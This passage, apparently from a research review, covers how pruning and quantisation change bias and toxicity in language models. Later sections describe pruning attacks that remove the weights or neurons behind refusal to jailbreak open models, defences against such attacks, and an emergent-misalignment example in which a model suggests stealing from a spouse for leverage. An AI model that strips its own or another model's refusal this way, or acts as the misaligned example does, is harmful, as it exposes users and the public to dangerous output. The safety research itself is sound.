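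Two of the paper's summary figures make the pattern look more general than it is. Of 180 comparisons between dense and pruned models, 141 showed a statistically significant difference, but that count includes random pruning and changes in either direction. The paper also reports that Mistral's percentage rise in bias was 24 times its percentage rise in perplexity. These percentages measure different things, and the percentage rise in a stereotype score depends heavily on where the score started. Gemma's score rose by 411% between the dense model and 70% sparsity, and Mistral's rose by 84% between the dense model and 50% sparsity, but the absolute increases were similar (0.267 and 0.237).

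### Losing the habit of answering "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal attribute the higher scores to a loss of caution. They say pruning makes a model worse at recognising that it lacks information, so it falls back on associations from its training text. The share of "unknown" answers did fall sharply. The table gives percentages for the dense models and for those pruned to 70% sparsity with Wanda. The figures for the other person are the remainder after subtracting the first two kinds of answer.

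| Model | Stereotyped person | "Unknown" | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, dense | 6.5 | 92.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 70% | 33.2 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| Mistral-7B, dense | 28.2 | 60.5 | 11.3 |
| Mistral-7B, 70% | 40.5 | 26.5 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, dense | 14.9 | 79.8 | 5.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 70% | 38.1 | 27.0 | 34.9 |

After pruning, the models named a person far more often instead of answering "unknown", but with less of a preference for the stereotyped person. Gemma's answers split into almost equal thirds, as they would if it were guessing. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) sets aside the "unknown" answers and measures how often the rest follow the stereotype. By this measure, the stereotyped person accounted for more than 70% of the remaining answers in the dense Mistral and Phi, but only 55% and 52% at 70% sparsity.

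Mistral's answers at 50% sparsity are harder to explain as guessing, because its scores for age and social class were well above 0.5, so it still preferred the stereotyped person in those two categories. Its overall score of 0.519 was close to the 0.5 that a model would get if it never answered "unknown" and chose between the two people at random.

Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda causes the loss because it keeps the weights that matter for ordinary text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. This follows from Wanda's score, which uses only the calibration text, here web pages. But they did not examine which weights Wanda removed, and Gemma and Phi stayed cautious at 50% sparsity with the same method and calibration text.

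The experiment also can't distinguish a loss of caution from a loss of reading ability, because it used only questions whose answers weren't in the story. A model that always said "unknown" would get a perfect score. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), which studies quantised models, also uses stories that contain the answer, where it counts "unknown" as a mistake. Testing pruned models on both versions would show whether they had become less cautious or just worse at understanding the story.

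### Toxic text and unequal treatment

A model can treat groups unequally without writing anything offensive, so Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measured unequal treatment and offensive output separately in *Beyond Perplexity*. They compressed Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions, each in sizes of 7 and 13 billion weights. They used four pruning methods, at sparsities from 10% to 60%, and three quantisation methods.

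Toxicity scores can improve because a model is breaking down. On prompts meant to draw out hate speech, the dense Llama-2-13B gave toxic replies 9.4% of the time. Removing 60% of the weights by magnitude cut this to 3.3%, but Xu and colleagues found that much of the output was no longer proper English and that the automated classifier rated it harmless. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT and Wanda kept the text more fluent, and the rate rose to 11.7% and 10.2%. The rate for the three quantised versions was 7.3% to 7.7%.

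Tülu-2-13B wrote almost no toxic text before pruning, and its average rate stayed below 1% in every pruned version. Another test gave a different picture. It asks the model to continue sentences about particular groups and uses a classifier to count the replies that show a lack of respect for them. These are the percentages for Tülu-2-13B:

| Subject | Dense | 4-bit (GPTQ) | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 4:8 | Wanda, 2:4 | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
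|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Disability | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 24.2 | 14.8 |
| Sexual orientation | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 11.6 |
| Gender | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 21.2 | 9.4 |
| Race | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

The 4:8 pattern keeps four weights in every eight, so all the pruned versions here have lost half their weights. The 2:4 pattern gives the method less choice about which weights to remove, and with Wanda it made disrespectful replies several times as common. Before instruction training, Llama-2-13B gave such replies 30% of the time for political ideology. Instruction training made them rare, but the 2:4 pattern completely undid that improvement for this subject. Quantising to 4 bits saves more memory than pruning half the weights, and it had little effect on the replies.

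On multiple-choice tests of stereotypes, bias stayed level or rose as sparsity increased, except with magnitude pruning. Even before compression, the models answered "unknown" to only 17% to 21% of the BBQ questions that the story leaves open, less often than if they had guessed at random, so pruning could not make them much less cautious. The pruned models also got worse at questions that the story answers, and their mistakes became more biased.

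Average bias scores hid larger changes for individual groups. With SparseGPT, removing another 10% of the weights could substantially shift the bias against a single group while the average hardly changed. Quantisation had this problem too. Storing Llama-2-13B in 8 bits raised its bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2.

Xu and colleagues also compared how well the models predicted tweets in African American English and in the English typical of white Americans. The dense Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 27.4 on the first set and 19.0 on the second. Pruning to 50% sparsity with Wanda raised these to 32.8 and 23.1, which left their ratio about the same. The pruned model still predicted the second set better than the dense model predicted the first. But the two sets contain different tweets, so dialect may not account for the whole gap.

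Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B to 50% sparsity either before or after training it to follow instructions. With Wanda, the model trained after pruning scored 39.6% on MMLU, compared with 36.7% for the one trained before pruning. Across the four pruning methods, training after pruning usually gave slightly less toxic text but more stereotyped answers overall. The researchers suggest that instruction training itself may increase stereotyping, because the dense Tülu-2 models were often slightly more biased than the Llama-2 models they came from.

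### Why a higher fairness score may not mean a fairer model

A benchmark published in August 2026 found 2:4 worse than 4:8 as well. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pruned models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. The overall score is the average of the four, and higher is better:

| Model and method | Overall, dense | 4:8 | 2:4 | Fairness, dense | 4:8 | 2:4 |
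|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B, SparseGPT | 64.0 | 58.6 | 53.9 | 44.7 | 32.7 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, Wanda | 64.0 | 61.4 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 54.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 59.5 | 57.3 | 53.8 | 36.0 | 44.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 59.5 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 55.2 | 53.9 | 51.6 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 55.2 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

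The overall score was lower with 2:4 in all six comparisons, but fairness was worse in three and better in three. Llama's fairness score doubled with Wanda and the 2:4 pattern, while its ethics score fell from 81.3 to 59.6 and its robustness score from 71.6 to 47.3.

Such a damaged model had probably not become twice as fair. One of the fairness tests checks whether a model takes sides on subjective questions, and a model that can no longer clearly favour one side may do well on it. Some small dense models also scored much higher on fairness than larger ones from the same family. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 71.8, while the 7-billion-weight version scored 28.3. The overall score includes fairness, so it probably understates the damage to Llama.

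Qwen2.5-7B is the only model that Lin and colleagues both pruned and quantised. Its overall score was 54.8 or 55.3 after 4-bit quantisation, depending on the method, and between 51.6 and 54.2 after pruning. Most of the difference came from robustness, which stayed at about 68 with quantisation and fell to between 53 and 61 with pruning. Neither kind of compression lowered the model's fairness score.

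### Adding pairs of sentences to SparseGPT's objective

*Debias-SparseGPT*, from September 2026, tries to prevent the damage during pruning. It uses 4,212 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". Let X₀ and X₁ hold a layer's activations for the two sides of the pairs, D = X₀ − X₁ the difference between them, and V the layer's weights after pruning and correction. The method minimises

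½‖WX₀ − VX₀‖² + ½‖WX₁ − VX₁‖² + ‖WD − VD‖²

The first two terms are SparseGPT's usual reconstruction error for each side. The third penalises any change in how differently the layer responds to the two sides. The Hessian becomes

H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2DDᵀ

and the rest of the procedure stays the same, so pruning takes about as long as before.

Suppose a row has the weights 1 and 2. Its inputs are 3 and 1 for the sentence about women, and 3 and −1 for the one about men, so the dense outputs are 5 and 1. Without the third term, H has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first weight's score is 1² × 18 = 18 and the second's is 2² × 2 = 8, so SparseGPT removes the second, which has the lower score. Both outputs are then 3. Adding the third term raises the second diagonal entry from 2 to 10 and the second weight's score from 8 to 40, so the method now removes the first weight. The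 outputs are then 2 and −2, which preserves the original difference of 4.

In this example, ordinary SparseGPT would have made the row's output identical for the two sentences, and the new term prevents that. The method therefore preserves the dense model's distinctions between groups, whether or not those distinctions are fair. Whether this leads to fewer stereotyped answers has to be tested.

The researchers tried it on nine models, using BBQ and UnQover, a similar set of questions that the text doesn't answer. The scores below are the percentage of "unknown" or "not stated" answers after removing one weight in every four, with both pruning methods calibrated on the same sentence pairs:

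| Model | UnQover, dense | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT | BBQ, dense | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 35.6 | 60.5 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 70.6 | 74.4 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 39.9 | 43.4 | 48.5 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 90.3 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
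| Aya-Expanse-8B | 33.3 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 55.1 |

On UnQover, the new method beat SparseGPT for all nine models, often by only a point or two. The paper's text also reports an improvement on BBQ for every model, but its tables show a lower score for four of the nine. Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, were within about half a point of SparseGPT's for most models and higher for the rest.

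The large gain for Llama may be fragile. When the researchers removed the same share of its weights without a fixed pattern, the new method scored only 34.9 on UnQover, compared with 27.3 for SparseGPT. They note that the dense Llama gave even its correct answers on this test an average probability of 55%, compared with 96% for Qwen2.5-7B. Small changes to the weights could therefore change many of Llama's answers.

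The benefit also shrank when they removed more weights. At 50% sparsity, Llama scored 28.6 on UnQover with the new method and 27.4 with SparseGPT, but the new method's BBQ score was lower, at 46.2 compared with 49.7. Both were far below the dense model's 76.4. Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher on UnQover at this sparsity, with 80.4 using the new method and 78.4 using SparseGPT.

With the 2:4 pattern, Qwen did worse with the new term than with SparseGPT on two of the three main tests, scoring 24.9 rather than 28.5 on UnQover and 48.2 rather than 50.4 on MMLU. It did slightly better on BBQ. The sentence pairs contain only about 4,000 different tokens, which is a narrow basis for choosing which half of a model's weights to remove. Adding 256 ordinary conversations to the calibration set raised the new method's scores to 47.3 on UnQover and 54.2 on MMLU, slightly ahead of SparseGPT with the same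 additions. The dense model scored 73.2 on UnQover and 68.7 on MMLU.

The 2:4 version of Qwen was faster, unlike the models that Rath and Maliakkal ran on Apple chips. On an NVIDIA A100, it produced 73 tokens per second with either pruning method, up from 27.5. The chip's support for 2:4 can at most double the speed, so something else in the set-up probably contributed to the gain.

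## Finding the weights behind refusal and behind harmful answers

Researchers normally use pruning to remove weights that a model can do without, but they can also use it to find the weights that a particular behaviour depends on. They remove a small set of weights and see which behaviours change, much as neurologists have learned about the brain from patients who lost a single ability after an injury.

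### Scoring weights for one behaviour

This kind of search uses two sets of text, one with examples of the behaviour and one with ordinary instructions and answers. It scores how important every weight is to each set. Many of the weights that score highest for the behaviour also help the model write anything, so removing them would damage all of its output. The method therefore removes only weights that score high for the behaviour and low for ordinary text. Suppose one weight scores 9 for the behaviour and 8 for ordinary text, while another scores 6 and 0.1. The method keeps the first weight and removes the second, even though the first matters more for the behaviour.

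The scores only predict what each weight does. To check the predictions, researchers remove the chosen weights and test the model on both the behaviour and the other abilities it should keep.

### Refusal in Llama-2 Chat

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that refusal in Llama-2 Chat depended on about 3% of the weights, which the model hardly needed for anything else. Removing these weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard multiple-choice tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the dense model. The researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of the successes may have been useless text, which the multiple-choice tests would not reveal.

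Many of the weights that mattered most for refusal also mattered for general ability, especially in the attention layers. A part of the model can also carry information about harm without being essential for refusal. In more than half of the attention heads, the activations alone were enough to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy, but looking for the heads that did this best was a poor way to find the weights that refusal needed.

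Wei and colleagues then removed the weights that mattered least for refusal, which made the model slightly more resistant to altered sampling and adversarial suffixes. Removing weights at random weakened both refusal and general ability, and accuracy fell below 50% once 10% of the weights were gone. These results fit Chhabra and Khalili's later finding that Wanda protects refusal better when calibrated on refusals. They also suggest that light pruning may have removed some weights that worked against refusal, which would be another explanation for the extra refusals Hasan and colleagues saw.

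Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals, even when the training text is harmless. The researchers tried to prevent this by freezing the weights most important for refusal during fine-tuning. In the smallest of three fine-tuning runs, freezing 67% of the weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. In the largest, it lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. If so, a behaviour can change even when the weights behind it are frozen.

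### A signed score for harmful answers

A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Two of the researchers on the Llama-2 study therefore joined a group that looked for the weights behind the harmful answers themselves. For a harmful request and a harmful answer to it, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, define the loss L as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. The loss is low when the model would readily write that answer. Each weight gets the score

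I(W_ij) = average of W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij over the harmful examples

The second factor is the weight's gradient. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W_ij, so the loss changes by about −I(W_ij). Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2. Its score is −0.1, and deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Deleting a weight with a positive score would make the harmful answer more likely, so the method removes only weights with strongly negative scores.

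The loss on harmful answers still has a nonzero gradient after training, unlike the training error in Optimal Brain Damage, because chat models are not trained to make those answers as likely as possible.

For ordinary text, Orgad and colleagues ignore the sign of the score and protect every weight with a strong influence in either direction. Das and colleagues also ignore the sign in their gradient score.

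### Removing one weight in 100,000

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers scored the weights on 412 harmful answers and 412 ordinary ones, then removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000. This share is thousands of times smaller than the 3% that Wei and colleagues found for refusal.

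To measure harmfulness, they used a classifier called StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1. A high score requires specific, relevant information, so gibberish scores low. These are the average scores before and after pruning in four of the tests:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 0.28 → 0.00 | – | – |
| Translated requests with role play | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
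| Very long jailbreak prompts | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

Dashes mark cases where the attack hardly worked on the dense Qwen models. Pruning reduced harmfulness in all the other cases, but the long prompts still worked fairly well on Llama. At one intermediate prompt length, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the dense one (0.25 versus 0.22).

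A low score could just mean that the pruned model refuses more often, so the researchers also tested versions that could no longer refuse, and began a harmful answer for the model to continue. Llama's score on new requests fell from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.46. Pruning had therefore impaired the models' ability to write harmful answers as well as making them refuse more often, but two of the three could still produce a good deal of harmful content. Many of the other replies were repetitive or incoherent.

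The reductions were larger, between 92% and 97%, on requests from the same collection as the scoring examples. Those figures are for the best of many pruning settings, so they are not a reliable estimate of the reduction on new requests.

General ability declined slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for Qwen2.5-14B, and average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 4 or 5 points. Instruction-following declined the most.

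Three further experiments tested whether the choice of weights mattered:

- **Random weights:** Removing the same number of weights, of similar size and from the same matrices, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability.
- **The next weights in the ranking:** Removing these reduced harmfulness too, but by less, especially in the Qwen models.
- **Weights for factual recall:** Removing the weights that scored highest for answering trivia questions also reduced the ability to write harmful answers, roughly in proportion to the loss of facts. The method therefore can't cleanly separate every ability from the rest of the model.

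### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues also scored the weights on one kind of harm at a time. When they used malware to find the weights and privacy violations to test the pruned model, they excluded examples that involved both, such as malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights found using malware alone also substantially reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. Almost every pair of harm types gave a similar result. The sets of weights for different kinds of harm overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions.

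The researchers conclude that different kinds of harmful answers rely on shared weights. These weights may help the model answer the sort of request it has learned to refuse, rather than represent harm as such. The effect of pruning on harmless financial questions fits this narrower reading, since models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless financial questions, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but Qwen2.5-14B apologised first in 73% of cases and Qwen2.5-32B in 46%. Neither had apologised before pruning.

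### How the weights separate during training

Harmful answers are easier to remove from chat models than from pretrained ones. With a loss of at most 5 points on trivia questions, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 47.5% in the version without chat training.

The developers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, released a copy from each stage of training, so Orgad and colleagues could follow the change from stage to stage. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they achieved without lowering the model's score on trivia questions by more than 10 points. In every test, they wrote the start of the harmful answer for the model to continue.

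| Latest training stage | Model able to refuse | Model unable to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
| Training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After training on example answers, pruning reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model refuse more often, and most of the reduction disappeared when the model could not refuse. After preference training, pruning also impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers. The researchers propose that safety training first teaches the model to refuse and later concentrates the weights needed for harmful answers into a small, separable set.

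A 10-point limit is loose for a model that scores at most 45% on these questions. With a 5-point limit, the reduction for models unable to refuse was 38.5% after training on example answers, 83.1% after preference training and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. The reduction still jumps after preference training, but reinforcement learning no longer increases it further.

Other models fit the pattern. The chat version of Mistral-7B had no explicit safety training, and pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 12.2% when it could not refuse and the limit was 5 points. Pruning reduced the harmfulness of the pretrained Qwen models by over 93%, which seems to break the pattern. But these models already gave refusals or warnings in at least 40% of replies, so their pretraining text probably contained examples of refusal.

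None of this proves that preference training causes the separation. Each OLMo stage adds more training of every kind, and nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical models with and without the safety data. Model size also matters. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion weights, could do so at 7 billion only by significantly reducing general ability, and had the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

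### Recognising harm without producing it

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2, and the quality of Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama still identified all the harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2% before pruning.

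The researchers had to write the start of the models' answers to get these scores. Without this help, both pruned models refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen2.5-14B also refused 91% of requests to classify something as harmful or not. Much of the understanding survived, but an ordinary user would rarely have seen it. A company could not use such a model for content moderation without first correcting the refusals.

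Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples brought back much of their harmful output, so pruning had not erased the knowledge behind it. The paper's main text says that fine-tuning "largely restores" the behaviour, while the appendix calls the recovery partial. The recovery looks less complete when the answers are judged more strictly. Another model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. The dense models had a median rating of 9 after the same fine-tuning, and the pruned ones received more low ratings. When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, the dense Llama produced a full specification, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these two answers similarly, at 0.95 and 0.81, so it overstated the recovery.

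### Why the weights are necessary but not sufficient

Removing the weights that Orgad and colleagues found greatly reduces harmful answers, but those weights can't produce such answers alone. When the researchers kept only these weights and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working.

Writing malware takes grammar and programming knowledge that the model also needs for harmless code. The method deliberately leaves out weights that matter for ordinary text, so it can find only the part of the mechanism behind harmful answers that ordinary text doesn't use.

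Even the claim that these weights are necessary applies only to the model as it stands. Some harmful answers survived pruning, and fine-tuning restored many others. Removing the next weights in the ranking also reduced harmfulness, so the set isn't unique. Refusal depended on a narrow band of layers, but the researchers had to remove weights across at least half of the model's layers to reproduce the full effect on harmful answers.

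### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B had learned to give bad medical advice. When a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether removing weights in advance could prevent this spread. They used three collections of training examples, covering bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each one, the procedure ran as follows:

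1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have this copy answer 1,000 other prompts from the same collection, and score the weights on its answers.
3. Remove the highest-ranked weights from the original model, leaving out those that matter for ordinary text.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and ask it eight open-ended questions.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and unrelated to the training topic. Pruning substantially reduced such answers for all the models and topics. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour, and gave bad medical advice about as readily as the dense ones after the same training. But when a user complained about their husband, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B suggested couples therapy or some time apart.

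In most cases, removing the weights found with one topic also reduced the spread from another. Removing random weights did not, and removing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally. Complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, so removing the weights behind one problem would not reliably prevent the other.

The method needs a copy of the model that has already learned the bad behaviour, so a developer would have to know roughly what to guard against. It can also damage other abilities. For example, Qwen2.5-14B did much worse at coding after pruning with the extreme sports examples.

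### Pruning "unsafe tickets" with a version of Wanda

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, also remove weights to make a model safer, but they use a version of Wanda's score that needs no gradients. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its work. They suggest that some of these subnetworks produce unsafe answers.

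They measure how active each input is while the model writes unsafe answers, and again while it writes safe ones, ignoring the prompt both times. A weight's score is

(|W_ij| × input size on unsafe answers) / (|W_ij| × input size on safe answers + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight's own size appears above and below the line, so it almost cancels out. The score therefore depends mainly on the input, and all the weights in one column get nearly the same score. This is much less precise than a score based on each weight's own gradient, which may be one reason why the method removes about 3% of the model rather than 0.001%.

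The procedure removes 10% of the weights in one matrix at a time, then recalculates the scores and chooses the next matrix. The best version keeps five candidate models at each step and favours those that find safe answers likely and unsafe ones unlikely. The table compares it with other approaches on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
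| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Preference training | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Long safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3% all at once | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Pruning step by step | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to write something harmful. Si and colleagues report that the refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2% after step-by-step pruning. The success rates of four automated jailbreaks fell from 46–54% to 1–22%.

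The model's usefulness fell by almost a full point out of ten, though the paper's abstract describes this loss as minimal, and it refused twice as many harmless requests as before. The drawbacks were somewhat different for two larger Mistral models. After pruning, the 23-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time, down from 15.8%, and refused 24.3% of harmless requests, up from 16.3%. Its usefulness fell from 8.90 to 8.06.

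Si and colleagues found that the pruned model processed unsafe prompts much as before, but gave much lower probability to the first token of an unsafe answer and higher probability to typical refusals. So the method may mainly make refusal more likely. Orgad and colleagues found that their pruning also made refusals more common, and they could show a separate effect on harmful answers only by testing models that were unable to refuse. The main results for "unsafe tickets" include no such test, so they don't show that the model lost any of its ability to write harmful content.

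### Spreading refusal over more weights

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, anyone can try to find and remove them from an open model. Two defences from 2026 train the model to refuse without those weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) first find the neurons that refusal depends on most. During preference training, they switch these neurons off a few at a time, starting with the most important, so that the rest of the model has to learn to refuse without them. They switch all the neurons back on at the end.

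They then ran three published attacks on the trained models, searching again for the neurons or the direction to remove. The table gives StrongREJECT scores without and with the defence. For the first attack, each request's score is its highest over five rounds of pruning.

| Model | First pruning attack | Second pruning attack | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
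| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The defence worked against all three attacks, although the researchers had used only the first attack's method of finding neurons. It protected Llama-3-8B best and the smaller Llama and Qwen models less well. When the researchers let the first attack remove three times as many neurons, the scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below those of the undefended models.

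Some of the benefit came from the extra preference training, but the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule also mattered. On Gemma, the same training without pruning lowered the score for the first attack from 0.71 to 0.52, and pruning random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. Switching off the refusal neurons all at once lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually lowered it to 0.23.

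The defence also reduced the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak prompt by 20 to 42 percentage points. The defended models refused no more than 4% of the harmless prompts in one test, but the training data included other prompts from the same collection, so the rate could be higher on harmless prompts from other sources.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) switches off the refusal neurons while training the model to refuse harmful requests. On harmless requests, all the neurons stay on and the model learns to match the original model's answers. SafeNeuron, an earlier defence, freezes the refusal neurons and trains the rest. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests succeeded after a pruning attack, and how Mask2Shield affected performance on school mathematics. Ying and colleagues took the SafeNeuron figures from the SafeNeuron paper.

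| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 183 | 35 | 73.6% → 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 | 79.2% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 20 | 7 | 63.9% → 61.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 | 78.2% → 79.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 | 33.2% → 26.5% |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 69 | 1 | 90.2% → 88.3% |

Mask2Shield reduced the number of successful requests on each of ten models, from 80–279 per model to 1–44. The attack searched for the refusal neurons again after training, so the reduction did not come only from protecting the original neurons. Mask2Shield beat SafeNeuron on five of the six models in the table. The exception was Gemma, which also lost the most mathematical ability.

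An attacker could respond by removing more neurons. Ying and colleagues tried this on a defended Llama model with 1 billion weights, and the attack success rate stayed below 6% however many they removed. By the time they had removed 10% of the candidate neurons, the model no longer wrote usable text. We would expect this if refusal now shared more of its weights with general ability, though neither paper directly measures how widely refusal has spread.

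Neither defence covers attackers who retrain the model. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could erode refusal even with most of the weights frozen, so spreading refusal over more weights may not help much against retraining. Resistance to a targeted attack also doesn't establish that refusal would survive ordinary compression. Wanda at 50% sparsity doesn't single out refusal, but it removes far more weights than these attacks do.
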